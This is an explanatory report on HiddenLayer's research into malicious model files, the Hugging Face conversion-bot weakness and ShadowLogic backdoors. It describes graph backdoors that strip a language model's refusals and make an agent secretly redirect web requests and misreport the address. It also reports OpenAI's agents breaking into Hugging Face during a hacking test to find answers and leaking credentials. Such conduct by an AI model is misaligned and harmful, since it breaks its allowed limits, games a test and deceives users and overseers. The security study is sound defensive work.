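# HiddenLayer's research on malicious AI models and the security of model hubs

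## How can opening a model file run someone else's code?

HiddenLayer is an American computer security company that sells tools for protecting AI systems. Since 2022 its researchers have studied how an attacker could use a shared AI model to deliver malicious software, or could build hidden behaviour into the model itself. They have also looked for weaknesses in model hubs, public sites where anyone can upload and download trained models. Training a large model takes a lot of money and computing power, so many organisations download an existing one and either use it directly or train it further on their own data. The largest hub, Hugging Face, hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of the software that reads one common type of model file.

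HiddenLayer's founders, including Christopher Sestito and Tanner Burns, came from Cylance, an antivirus firm whose product used a machine-learning model to detect malware. In 2019 attackers learned enough about that model to write malware it would miss, and HiddenLayer traces its origin to that incident. The company was founded in 2022, is based in Austin, Texas, and had raised over $155 million by September 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*. Its research group is called Synaptic Adversarial Intelligence.

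HiddenLayer sells a scanner that checks model files for malicious content, and it often recommends the scanner in its research posts. Its *Machine Learning Threat Roundup* (2023), for example, ends by saying that the scanner detects every model in the post. The company therefore has a commercial reason to describe the danger as large. Outsiders can check much of the technical work, because HiddenLayer published code and the digital fingerprints of the files it found, but its statements about how often attackers use these methods are harder to check.

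### What a model file contains

A trained neural network is mostly a long list of numbers. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the output is useful. To share the trained network, a developer saves the numbers and a description of how they fit together to a file (serialization), which someone else's program later loads (deserialization).

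ResNet18, a small model that recognises objects in photographs, has about 44 MB of these numbers. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, saves them in a zip archive as large arrays called tensors. The dangerous part of the archive is a much smaller file that holds the instructions for rebuilding the tensors, written in pickle, Python's built-in serialization format.

A pickle file is a program. The security firm Trail of Bits explained how it works to a machine-learning audience in *Never a dill moment* (2021). When Python loads a pickle, a simple interpreter carries out the file's instructions one at a time and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile where it adds and removes items at the top. To rebuild a list of two numbers, it puts an empty list on the stack, then the two numbers, then moves the numbers into the list. At the stop instruction, the item on top of the stack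 is the loaded object. The interpreter has about 70 instructions, most of which only build data in this way, and it has no loops, conditions or arithmetic.

Programmers want to save objects of types they have defined themselves, and to rebuild one, the interpreter has to fetch the right piece of Python and call it. One instruction therefore imports any named item from any Python module, and another calls it with arguments from the file. A legitimate file uses these instructions to call a function that rebuilds a tensor, but a malicious file can use them to call the function that passes a command to the operating system. The call happens during loading, before the user runs the model. Loading can then continue and return a working model, so the user may notice nothing. Even the import alone can be enough to run malicious code, since importing a Python module runs the code in it.

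Python's documentation has long included the warning "Only unpickle data you trust." Trail of Bits reported its concerns to PyTorch's maintainers in January 2021. They replied that they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for making sure a third party's model was trustworthy. Trail of Bits thought this insufficient and released Fickling, a tool that works out what a pickle file would do without running it. Such a tool cannot reject every file that calls a function, because ordinary PyTorch models do so too.

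A cleaner solution is a file format that contains no instructions, and Hugging Face created safetensors for this purpose. A safetensors file begins with a header of at most 100 MB that describes each tensor, and the rest is raw numbers. The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, and the file cannot make the program do anything else. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes safetensors as the default format for distributing models on the company's hub. A conversion bot on the hub also offers owners of pickle models a safetensors copy.

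Pickle is still in use. *PickleFuzzer* cites an estimate that 80% of openly shared models were pickle-based in 2023. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle models in 929 of them, or 9.3%. A large decline seems likely, but the two figures cover different sets of models, so the difference between them does not measure it. The most popular of the 929 repositories had 7.2 million monthly downloads, and the publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

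*PickleBall* (2025) reports 1.70 billion monthly downloads of repositories that hold both a pickle and a safetensors copy, but a user who downloads from such a repository may never load the pickle.

### Ransomware inside an image classifier

HiddenLayer published its best-known early demonstration, *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware* (Wickens, Janus and Bonner, 2022), in December 2022. The team altered a copy of ResNet18 so that loading it started Quantum, a real strain of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment). Researchers usually demonstrate such attacks by making the target computer open its calculator, but the team chose ransomware because they hoped it would get the attention of people who run corporate security.

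The attack had two parts. The first, which is easy to overrate, was hiding the ransomware in the model's weights. PyTorch typically stores each weight as a 32-bit number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the rough size and 23 for the precise value. The last of those 23 bits are like the final digits of a long decimal, so someone can overwrite them with other data and barely change the weight.

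HiddenLayer's example starts from a weight of −0.0078125. Setting its last eight bits to one changes the weight to about −0.0078127, a difference of roughly one part in 33,000. Setting nearly all the bits after those that store the sign and rough size would almost double the weight, so the method changes only the last bits.

ResNet18 is a very small model by current standards, but its largest layers each hold 2,359,296 weights. Using one bit of each weight in one of these layers provides about 295 kB of storage, and using eight bits provides about 2.4 MB. The team's worked example used three bits per weight, enough to store about 885 kB in a single layer.

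Wickens and colleagues gave no accuracy figures for their altered ResNet18. To support the claim that a model still works after such changes, they pointed to *EvilModel* (Wang, Liu and Cui, 2021). Wang and colleagues had gone much further, replacing three of the four bytes in each weight they used. They fitted 36.9 MB of malware into a 178 MB image classifier, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They built on StegoNet, a research project that had proposed four ways to hide malware in a model's weights, and on a method proposed by the Chinese company Tencent.

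However, malware in the weights can't run by itself. It is stored as slightly unusual numbers, and using the model only multiplies them. Wang and colleagues therefore assumed that a separate program was already running on the victim's machine, ready to extract the malware and start it, which means the attacker would already have broken in.

HiddenLayer's team removed the need for that program by adding an instruction to the pickle file. When PyTorch loaded the altered model, the instruction ran a short script that collected the hidden bits as PyTorch rebuilt the tensors, checked that they were complete and started the ransomware. The attack depended on this instruction. Hiding the ransomware in the tensors made it harder for antivirus software to find, but an attacker who did not care about concealment could have put the malicious script straight into the pickle. A safetensors copy of the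 same model could still contain every bit of the ransomware and would be harmless to load, because nothing in the file would run it.

HiddenLayer did all of this on its own test machine, without involving a hub or a victim. The test showed that the whole chain works on a computer that loads an untrusted pickle. The researchers acknowledged how much they drew on others' work. In an interview, CyberWire's *Can ransomware turn machines against us?* (2023), Bonner said that the researchers were "by no means the first" to release tools of this kind, and that an attacker would need very little skill to use them.

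HiddenLayer's researchers had limited success using the statistics of a model's weights to detect data hidden in them, and concluded that defenders do better to look for the instructions that would run it. They also advised opening downloaded models only in an isolated environment, preferring formats that cannot run code, and signing models so that users can detect tampering. They judged that nine of the 16 formats they compared could run code when loaded.

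### Malicious files from 2022 and 2023

After the post appeared, readers asked whether HiddenLayer had seen anyone do this outside a laboratory. Two weeks later, HiddenLayer's *Pickle Files* (2022) described three malicious pickle files that unknown people had uploaded to public repositories in January, July and November 2022. HiddenLayer linked them, respectively, to Cobalt Strike, Mythic and Metasploit, which are toolkits for controlling a computer remotely after a break-in. Professional testers use these toolkits to imitate attackers with the owner's permission, and criminals use them too.

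HiddenLayer identified no victim and conceded that it could not be sure anyone had used the files in a real attack, because it knew too little about where they came from. It argued that research or authorised testing was less likely because the internet addresses in the files had turned up in connection with other malware. This is reasonable circumstantial evidence, but testers and criminals use the same tools, so shared addresses do not justify HiddenLayer's further claim that the files "definitively prove" that adversaries were looking into the method.

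These files are weak evidence about AI models for another reason. According to HiddenLayer's own breakdown, each contains only a script and the instruction to run it, with no model weights. One had the filename of a website icon. The files show that somebody was using pickle to carry malware, a somewhat older and broader problem than malicious models.

The February 2023 roundup did concern actual models, though very small ones. HiddenLayer had found them on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus products. The same person, apparently in Taiwan, had uploaded two of them within six minutes in November 2022. Loading either one opened a reverse shell, an outgoing connection that gives whoever receives it control of the computer's command line. But the first connected to the machine it was running on, and the second to a private address that works only inside a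 local network. Both filenames began with "rs", which HiddenLayer read as "reverse shell". The company thought the files were probably part of a security test but could not rule out a targeted attack.

The third model, uploaded in February 2023, most resembled HiddenLayer's own demonstration. Its pickle instructions extracted a script from the weights of a second model inside the file and ran it. The script, named "benign.py", only displayed a message telling the user that the computer was compromised and to check files properly next time. It was uploaded about 30 minutes after it was created, and HiddenLayer supposed that a researcher or an attacker was testing whether antivirus products would detect it.

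No product on VirusTotal flagged any of the three models, which is the firmest result in the roundup. The evidence for real attacks was much weaker. Bonner told CyberWire that same month that the team was "just starting to uncover" attacks in the wild, a stronger claim than the company's written findings supported.

### What PyTorch changed

These demonstrations and samples date from when PyTorch would call any function named in a pickle file. Since version 2.6, which PyTorch (2025) released on 29 January 2025, its loading function has by default refused to import what the file names and called only functions on an approved list. In *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki called the old behaviour "inherently unsafe" and cited a recent case in which an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance sabotaged large training runs, partly by planting code in saved models.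 Unlike HiddenLayer's samples, that case has a known victim, but the attacker was an insider, so it is weak evidence about the risk from strangers on a public hub.

The new default would stop the December 2022 attack as HiddenLayer built it. It does not protect people who use older versions or who switch the restriction off, which some older files require. The restricted loader also had a serious fault, which version 2.10.0 fixed. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes how a specially made file could corrupt the computer's memory and potentially run code even with the restriction on. The manual page for PyTorch's loading function, *torch.load*, still warns users never to load data from an untrusted source.

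## How could Hugging Face's conversion bot have been hijacked?

A program that converts a pickle model to safetensors usually has to load the pickle first. Hugging Face's conversion service therefore loaded pickles at the request of strangers, although PyTorch's manual tells users never to load data from untrusted sources. In February 2024 HiddenLayer showed that a stranger could use a malicious pickle to run code on the service's machine. It argued that the attacker could then propose tampered models to any repository on the hub under the name of an official Hugging Face account.

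HiddenLayer published the research on 21 February 2024 in a post titled *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, also known as "Silent Sabotage". Security Boulevard's *Security Vulnerabilities Popping Up on Hugging Face’s AI Platform* (2024) names the researchers as Eoin Wickens and Kasimir Schulz. Wickens had also worked on the ransomware demonstration.

### From a model file to the bot's account

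The service was a web page on Spaces, the part of Hugging Face where users can run their own small applications. A user typed in the name of a repository, the folder on the hub that holds a model's files. The service downloaded the PyTorch file, loaded it and saved the tensors in a safetensors file. An account named SFconvertbot then opened a pull request, a proposal to add the new file to the repository, which changed nothing until the repository's owner accepted it. In the standard text of these pull requests, Hugging Face described the new file as "safe in the sense that no arbitrary code can be put into it."

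Anyone could request a conversion of any public model, and the bot would then send the model's owner a pull request, even if the owner had not asked for one. To convert a private repository, users entered their own token, a secret string that lets a program act as a given account.

An attacker would upload a model whose pickle file runs code when loaded, then ask the service to convert it. The service used PyTorch's loading function without the restricted mode that later became the default, so the attacker's code would run on the service's machine. The same program opened the pull requests, so it kept the bot's token in an environment variable (a setting that the operating system passes to a program). The attacker's code could read the token and send it to the attacker, who could then open pull requests anywhere on the hub as SFconvertbot.

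An attacker could also attack without stealing the bot's token. Code running inside the service could alter the conversion program so that the real bot offered owners a tampered copy of each model it converted. The altered program could also collect the tokens of people converting private repositories, which the attacker could use to open every private model and dataset those people could access.

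Hugging Face ran the service in a container, which separates an application from the other software on the company's servers, so HiddenLayer thought most of the risk fell on the repositories and their users, and much less on Hugging Face itself. The container limited what the attacker's code could reach directly, but an attacker could still use the token, which would work from any computer.

The tampered file could still be a valid safetensors file, because the format does not check whether the numbers inside are the ones the developer trained. An attacker could swap in a worse model, or one with a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

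### What HiddenLayer tested

The researchers started with a copy of the converter on their own computer. They gave it a version of AlexNet, an early image-recognition model, with added code to print the word "hi". The word appeared, so the code had run, but the conversion failed. The converter stopped if the original and new files differed in size by more than 1%, and the added code had pushed the difference over that limit. However, the added code ran before this check, so the researchers could use it to change the running converter and skip the check.

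The researchers then submitted an altered model to the live service, which converted it, and the bot opened a pull request in their test repository. They also had a model's code contact a web server outside Hugging Face, and the server received the request. This is direct evidence that a stranger's code could run on the service's machine and communicate with outside servers.

The researchers did not take the bot's token or send a forged pull request. They knew from the service's source code where the program kept the token, and the bot needed one to open pull requests. The theft would very likely have worked, but this is an inference from the code and the live tests.

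The evidence that an attacker could have tampered with other people's conversions is weaker. HiddenLayer tested this on its own Space, which used the same web framework as the conversion service but did not convert models. The Space ran whatever code the user typed in and then called a function that always returned "Hello World!" The researchers typed in code that replaced this function with one that returned "pwned". When they reloaded the page and entered a harmless input, the answer was still "pwned", so the application had not restarted and the change had persisted.

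HiddenLayer wrote that it had "now proved" that an attacker could run code whenever someone tried to convert a model. Its test on a replica does not prove this about the official service, which Hugging Face might have set up to restart more often or to isolate conversions from each other. The live test makes the claim plausible, because skipping the size check meant altering the real converter during at least one conversion. HiddenLayer had good reason to use a replica, because testing whether such a change lasted on the official service would have meant interfering with a service that other people were using.

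### The 2023 audit

Trail of Bits had described the first part of this attack almost a year earlier. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open AI models, had hired the firm to review the safetensors software, and two consultants spent a week on it in March 2023. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) listed ten problems in their report, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, and rated none of them as high severity.

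The eighth finding was that the script for converting PyTorch models loaded pickle files without restriction. The consultants described how an attacker could upload a malicious model to Hugging Face and run code on the hub when the hub converted it. They rated the attack as easy but left the severity "undetermined" because they did not know whether Hugging Face was running the script on its hub, or what protections it would have there.

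Dahlgren and colleagues recommended that Hugging Face warn users not to run the script on untrusted files and, in the long term, either switch on PyTorch's restricted mode or remove the script. Hugging Face added a warning and a request for confirmation. In April 2023 Trail of Bits reviewed the change and marked the problem as resolved.

When HiddenLayer examined the conversion script in 2024, a warning appeared if someone ran it from the command line, but the web service still loaded files without restriction. The warning can protect someone who runs the script on their own computer and decides not to trust a file, but it does little for a public service meant to convert strangers' files.

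EleutherAI announced the results under the title *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. That was a reasonable conclusion about the format, and HiddenLayer's research did not contradict it. The weakness was in the program that converted pickle files to safetensors. HiddenLayer's contribution was to show that the live service had this weakness and to work out what an attacker could do with the bot's identity.

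### How many models were at risk?

HiddenLayer reported that the bot had made 42,657 contributions on Hugging Face. This number gives an idea of how widely the bot operated, but it is not a count of accepted pull requests or tampered models.

The company also looked at the ten most downloaded models from Google and the ten most downloaded from Microsoft. Those that had accepted a change from the bot together had 16,342,855 downloads in the previous month. One automated system can download a model many times, so this is not a count of people. The figure shows how far a tampered file could have spread if an attacker had hijacked the service and the owners of these models had accepted its changes.

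A third figure, 905, is the total number of models that Google and Microsoft hosted on Hugging Face, but only some of their repositories had accepted changes from the bot. HiddenLayer's press release, *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform*, describes a greater danger than the research supports. HiddenLayer identified no user harmed by the weakness.

HiddenLayer reported no compromised models and had no evidence that anyone had hijacked the service, though it asked whether someone might already have done so. This is limited reassurance, because its explicit statement that it had seen no sign of compromise concerned only one Google image model, which had 3,836,972 downloads in the previous month.

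The model's owner still had to approve the bot's pull request. HiddenLayer believed that owners widely accepted these requests without question because they trusted an official account offering a safer file. Its main example was the same Google model, whose owners had accepted the bot's pull request but rejected another that proposed a change to the description. This one case suggests that the bot's name made approval more likely, but HiddenLayer did not publish an acceptance rate.

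Conversion is supposed to leave a model's numbers unchanged, so an owner could check a proposed file by using a program to compare it with the original. Reading the file would not work, because it consists almost entirely of numbers. HiddenLayer advised owners to investigate their repositories for tampering, but it did not report comparing the files of models that the bot had already converted.

### What Hugging Face changed

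HiddenLayer said it contacted Hugging Face before publication to give the company time to shut down the service or add protections. Hugging Face does not appear to have published a reply or announced a fix, so the evidence about what it changed is indirect.

One version of the code in the official service's Hugging Face repository loads pickle files without restriction. A user's copy of the converter on Hugging Face, from June 2024 or earlier, turns on the restricted mode that Trail of Bits had recommended. The user may have copied a fix from the official version or made the change independently. PyTorch's newer default would also protect the service if the service runs a recent version of PyTorch and does not override that default.

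The conversion service remained in use after HiddenLayer's research. In October 2025, Hugging Face's documentation page *Convert weights to safetensors* still recommended it as the easiest way to convert a model and described it as downloading the pickle file and opening a pull request.

Restricted loading would stop HiddenLayer's attack at the first step, but the design would still be weak because one program would both open untrusted files and hold a powerful token. This matters because the restricted loader has also had a serious fault. A safer design would load the file on a machine with no token and no internet connection, and pass only the tensors to a separate program that opens the pull request. HiddenLayer similarly said that an application performing an important community service should not run arbitrary code, even in a sandbox.

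In June, a few months after the research appeared, Dataconomy (2024) reported that Hugging Face had detected unauthorised access to Spaces secrets, the private values (such as tokens) that applications on Spaces use. Hugging Face suspected that someone had obtained some of these secrets, revoked a number of tokens and notified the people affected. The report does not connect this incident with the conversion bot.

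### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 an attacker did break into Hugging Face's own systems, using a malicious dataset uploaded to the hub. The dataset exploited flaws in the software that automatically processes uploads of this kind. One flaw exposed the processing machine's environment variables, including secrets and tokens, and another let the attacker run code, according to the company's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The weakness resembles the one in the conversion service, because a machine that held valuable credentials was opening files from strangers, though the flaws had nothing to do with pickle. The attacker was a group of AI agents, which OpenAI (2026) identified as its own models. OpenAI had been testing them on a set of hacking problems, and they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

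The agents used stolen credentials to move further into the company's internal systems. On 16 July, Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and that its published software was clean. The later timeline added that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the test. OpenAI reported in August that the agents had also altered a private code repository and opened a draft pull request there, but that nothing from it had reached a release. An attacker with different aims might have used the same access to target models that other people download.

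The agents stored their tools and stolen data in public Hugging Face repositories. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes 510 files that the company recovered from two of these repositories, out of 544 it had listed. Some contained credentials that were still valid when the agents posted them, so anyone who found the repositories at the time could have used them. One file held 55 sets of configuration data from Hugging Face's internal systems. The evidence covers only the activity that passed through these two repositories, over about eight and a half hours of an operation that lasted roughly 108 hours. Many of the files were encrypted, and none showed how the agents first got in. HiddenLayer acknowledged that it could not settle questions of motive from the files or independently prove where they came from.

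## How does ShadowLogic hide a backdoor in a model without malicious code?

An attacker can make a model misbehave by changing what it computes, even if the model file contains no code that runs during loading. HiddenLayer demonstrated one way to do this in October 2024. In *ShadowLogic*, Wickens, Schulz and Bonner (2024) put backdoors into finished models, without retraining them, by adding a few ordinary operations to each model's computational graph. This graph lists the operations that a model performs on its input and the order in which data flows through them.

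### What a computational graph contains

To run a model, a program needs both the weights and the graph, which specifies which numbers to multiply by which weights, and in what order. In ResNet, the family of image classifiers that HiddenLayer also used for its ransomware demonstration, the graph starts with a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue. Successive layers of operations combine these values with the weights. The last layer produces 1,000 scores, one for each category, and the program reports the category with the highest score.

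A safetensors file holds no graph, so the user's software has to supply one, usually as Python code that defines the model. ONNX, a format that many companies use to run finished models, stores the graph and the weights together. Wickens and colleagues used ONNX, but they wrote that the method works for any format that saves a graph, including those of TensorFlow, CoreML and OpenVINO.

An ONNX graph can compare two values or choose between two results, as well as multiply and add. Legitimate models use these operations too, but an attacker can combine them into extra logic unrelated to the model's task.

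### A red square that turns dogs into fish

A ShadowLogic backdoor has a check for the trigger, a replacement output, and a switch that decides whether to use the replacement. In the ResNet demonstration, the check looked for pure red pixels and returned one if it found any and zero otherwise. The replacement was a large addition to the score for "tench", a freshwater fish. The switch multiplied this addition by the result of the check. A picture with a red square therefore got a tench score far above its other scores, while a picture without one kept its normal label.

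The team tested 11 pictures, including three breeds of dog, a hammer and a parachute, each with and without a red square in the corner. The altered model labelled all 11 marked pictures "tench" and gave the clean ones the same labels as the original model. The square did not cause the original model to mislabel the pictures. Although the test was small, the result on clean pictures would hold for any picture that doesn't set off the check, because adding zero to a score cannot change it. An ordinary photograph containing a pure red pixel would set off the check, so a real attacker would want a rarer trigger. Wickens and colleagues said that a trigger could also be invisible.

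In a second version, the trigger was the model's own answer. Whenever ResNet recognised a German shepherd, the altered graph changed the answer to Pomeranian. The team called this "far more inconspicuous", which is true of the pictures because they need no red square, but anyone who tested the model on a few German shepherds would notice the problem.

The team also altered YOLO, an object detector common in smart cameras, so that it stopped reporting a person when a cup was also in view. An attacker could trigger this by carrying a cup, without touching the camera or its images. The third target was Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft language model. When a prompt contained the word "ShadowLogic", the model output "Model has been jailbroken, will now follow all instructions". This was false because the backdoor only forced the model to produce that sentence and left its safeguards in place.

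These backdoors can only change the model's output. They cannot open a file, start a program or contact an attacker, as malicious code in a pickle can. *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs*, by the security firm JFrog, lists this type of backdoor as a threat that acts when someone queries a model, not when someone loads it. PyTorch's restricted loader therefore offers no protection against it, and neither do scanners that look for dangerous pickle instructions.

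### Does the backdoor survive further training?

Models learned most earlier backdoors during training. In BadNets, which New York University researchers described in 2017, the attacker adds a trigger to some of the training pictures and gives them a wrong label. The model learns to connect the trigger with that label and stores the connection in its weights. The attacker needs control over the training or its data, and later training can weaken the connection.

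HiddenLayer claimed from the start that ShadowLogic does not have this weakness. In its summary of the October 2024 post, the company wrote that the backdoors persist through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data), so an attacker could control "any downstream application" of a hijacked model. The post includes no fine-tuning test, but the company published one in August 2025.

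In *Persistent Backdoors*, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) trained a small network to detect whether a picture contains a person, as a security camera might. They asked ChatGPT to add a ShadowLogic backdoor that would make the network output "no person" whenever the top left corner contained a red square. For comparison, they built a learned backdoor by fine-tuning the original model on a dataset in which 30% of the pictures of people had a red square and the wrong label. They then fine-tuned both backdoored models on clean data, as a company might do with a model it had downloaded.

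| Model | Accuracy on clean pictures | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no backdoor | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| ShadowLogic | 76.77% | 100% |
| ShadowLogic after clean fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Learned backdoor | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Learned backdoor after clean fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

The original model had no backdoor, so its 36.16% is presumably the share of marked pictures it would have labelled "no person" anyway. The final 35.68%, after clean fine-tuning, is about the same, so the fine-tuning had already erased the learned backdoor. Ring and Divyanshu wrote only that it had more than halved the backdoor's success and that longer training would weaken the backdoor further.

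The ShadowLogic backdoor survives fine-tuning, which follows almost directly from its design. Fine-tuning adjusts weights, and the added check has none because it compares pixels with fixed values. The backdoor also kept working after the researchers converted the model to ONNX and then to TensorRT, a format for Nvidia's chips.

The learned backdoor was weak, though. It lowered the model's accuracy by nine percentage points and worked on fewer than three-quarters of the marked pictures. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, had produced a much better BadNets backdoor. It cut a classifier's accuracy on marked pictures to 10.1%, about the level of guessing, and barely lowered it on clean ones. When they fine-tuned a traffic-sign model that had a BadNets backdoor, the backdoor faded only slowly. Ring and Divyanshu's test therefore shows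 that fine-tuning can erase a learned backdoor, but not that it will always do so quickly.

Loading the backdoored model's weights into the clean PyTorch definition should also produce a working model without the ShadowLogic backdoor, though the researchers did not test this. The definition is the Python code that lists the model's layers and controls how data passes through them. ChatGPT wrote the backdoor into this code. The clean and backdoored versions list the same layers and differ only in how they pass data through them.

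Research from the University of Cambridge and elsewhere supports this. In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained models with and without such backdoors from the same random starting point. The finished weights were identical to the last bit, so they contained no trace of the backdoor.

So the backdoor persists for as long as the user keeps the attacker's graph or definition. Anyone who runs a downloaded ONNX file keeps the graph it contains. Many people who load a model from Hugging Face with PyTorch use a definition from a standard software library, so they would be safe from this attack unless someone had tampered with the library. But some models come with their own definition. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) point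 out that widely used models from Microsoft and Salesforce require users to let the publisher's code run, so a request for this permission is little warning that something is wrong.

### Language models and agents

Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) built a backdoor that switched off much of a language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, rather than only making the model claim that it had been jailbroken. Their conference paper, *ShadowLogic*, shares its short title with the 2024 post. They tested the backdoor on Phi-3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B with requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. The attack success rate rose from 0% for the unmodified models to 62% for Phi-3 and 70% for Llama. Responses took about 1.2% longer, or roughly 5 milliseconds on top of 400, which a user would not notice.

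Someone who already has a model's files can remove its safeguards without a backdoor, so the main danger is to other people's services. If a company unknowingly ran the altered model behind a public chatbot, anyone who knew the trigger phrase could get answers the company believed it had blocked. Schulz and colleagues found that ordinary answers looked the same as before, but gave no benchmark scores.

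The researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning in a language model. They thought it plausible because the backdoor in the small person detector did. The trigger check should survive because it also uses fixed operations, which fine-tuning doesn't change. But this backdoor acts on the model's internal values, and further training could change how the model responds to that, so the trigger might no longer remove refusals.

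Some later papers also claim more persistence than the original research reported. Schulz and colleagues cite Ring and Divyanshu as showing that such backdoors can survive "fine-tuning or pruning" (pruning removes parts of a network that seem unimportant), but Ring and Divyanshu reported no pruning test. In *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) write that ShadowLogic survives full retraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, but the HiddenLayer post they cite reports no retraining.

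In January 2026 HiddenLayer applied the idea to agents, language models that can use tools such as a web browser. An agent uses a tool by writing a short structured request, which another program carries out. Divyanshu (2026), in *Agentic ShadowLogic*, added a backdoor to Microsoft's Phi-4 that changed the address when the model wrote a request to fetch a web page. The request went to a server the researcher controlled, which recorded it and forwarded it to the intended site. The user received the expected page and an answer that named the original address.

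This backdoor needs no secret phrase because something the agent does in normal use triggers it. The graph still cannot contact the internet, but it can change the instructions of a program that does. In a second demonstration, the researcher's server added a hidden instruction to the page it returned, and the model then gave the original address even though the user had asked which address it had fetched.

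Divyanshu showed that the attack works in a test set-up but gave no success rate, and relied on the earlier research for the claim that it survives fine-tuning. The changed address appears in the tool request, even if the user never sees it. A company that records its agents' requests could find it, and one that lets agents contact only approved sites would block the request.

### Was the method new?

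ShadowLogic's central idea was at least two years old when Wickens and colleagues described it as a "novel method". In June 2022, Bober-Irizar and colleagues published a backdoor that is built into a model's architecture, meaning its layers and the connections between them. A small checkerboard pattern triggers it. The researchers discarded all the weights of a backdoored model and retrained it from scratch to recognise the faces of 12 celebrities, which is a harder test of persistence than HiddenLayer's fine-tuning. In their example, the retrained model identified every face with a checkerboard in the corner as Will Smith.

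That backdoor could not recognise a trigger of the attacker's choice or force a chosen answer, and it used operations that ONNX did not support. Langford and colleagues removed these limitations in February 2024, eight months before HiddenLayer's post. They showed how to build a detector for any trigger from ordinary operations without weights, and how to add it before or after training. They tested 12 types of backdoor on a small image classifier, and each one worked every time without reducing accuracy on clean pictures. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also cite DeepPayload, a 2021 attack that inserted a backdoor into an already compiled neural network (one converted into the form in which it runs). HiddenLayer did something similar with ONNX files.

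The October 2024 post discusses BadNets and another paper on backdoors in weights, but none of this work on architecture. HiddenLayer may have arrived at the idea independently. It added practical demonstrations on an object detector, language models and an agent, using a file format that companies use in their products.

### How hard is it to find?

HiddenLayer's own publications contradict the 2024 post's warning of "undetectable backdoors". The post's diagrams of the altered ResNet graph show the added branches in red. In Ring and Divyanshu's diagrams, the clean person detector is a single path from input to output, and the backdoored one has three extra branches that check the red, green and blue values. Schulz and colleagues disguised their trigger logic but still wrote that ShadowLogic introduces "identifiable structural changes". Ring and Divyanshu's post and the post on agents both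 end by saying that HiddenLayer's scanner detects the backdoor.

There is good evidence that the usual ways of testing a model will miss a ShadowLogic backdoor. The person detector's accuracy on clean pictures was 76.77% both with and without the backdoor, and a check of the weights would find nothing wrong.

People who read a model's code also tend to miss such backdoors. Langford and colleagues told 11 students and researchers that the code might contain a backdoor and gave them two minutes per model. The participants found the backdoor in 37% of the cases where there was one, and often suspected harmless code. Briglia and colleagues gave 14 reviewers, mostly PhD students, 15 minutes to look at four files, two of which contained a backdoor. None of the reviewers raised a security concern. After a warning and five more minutes, one of them found one of the two backdoors.

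Both studies were small, and the participants read Python code under time pressure, which is different from examining an ONNX graph. Langford and colleagues considered the finished graph one of the clearest places to look. They added that harmless graphs, such as that of one version of YOLO, can look suspicious too.

Automatic scanners face the same difficulty. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*, a scan record from July 2026, marks a model published by Nvidia as "suspicious" because the scanner found a pattern resembling an architectural backdoor. A similar scanner had flagged suspected backdoors on Hugging Face, but Childress and colleagues noted in 2025 that no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger them. In its posts, HiddenLayer shows its scanner catching the company's own backdoors, but does not say how many harmless models the scanner flags or whether it finds backdoors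 that others have built.

Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs. Briglia and colleagues built a detector that learns how a model's internal values normally change from layer to layer and flags unusual patterns. On one model, it caught all 500 prompts that contained the trigger and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. On another, it caught 92.4% and wrongly flagged about 10%. This kind of detector might miss the ResNet backdoor, which changes only the final scores, because the backdoor they tested altered values in the middle of the model.

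### What a hash can show

Schulz and colleagues recommend hashing the whole graph. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different one. They argue that ordinary checksums, which work the same way, are ineffective against ShadowLogic. That is true if the checksum covers only the weights, but a checksum of a complete ONNX file would also change, because the file contains the graph. Fine-tuning can change every weight without changing the graph, so a company that hashes the graph separately could still compare its fine-tuned model with the original.

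A hash can only show whether two graphs are the same. If Microsoft published the hash of its Phi-3 graph, a user could tell that a stranger's copy was different. But if the stranger trained a new model and built in the backdoor before release, its published hash would match the backdoored graph. Schulz and colleagues therefore propose a public registry of hashes for verified models, which would be only as reliable as the process for deciding that a graph is clean.

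A hash that differs from a trusted original's does not prove tampering, because software that optimises a model for a particular chip also changes the hash by rearranging the model's graph. Comparing the two graphs operation by operation is more informative because it shows what someone has added. In the person detector, a reviewer would see three new branches leading from the input and would have good reason to investigate them.

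## Should every model be treated as executable code?

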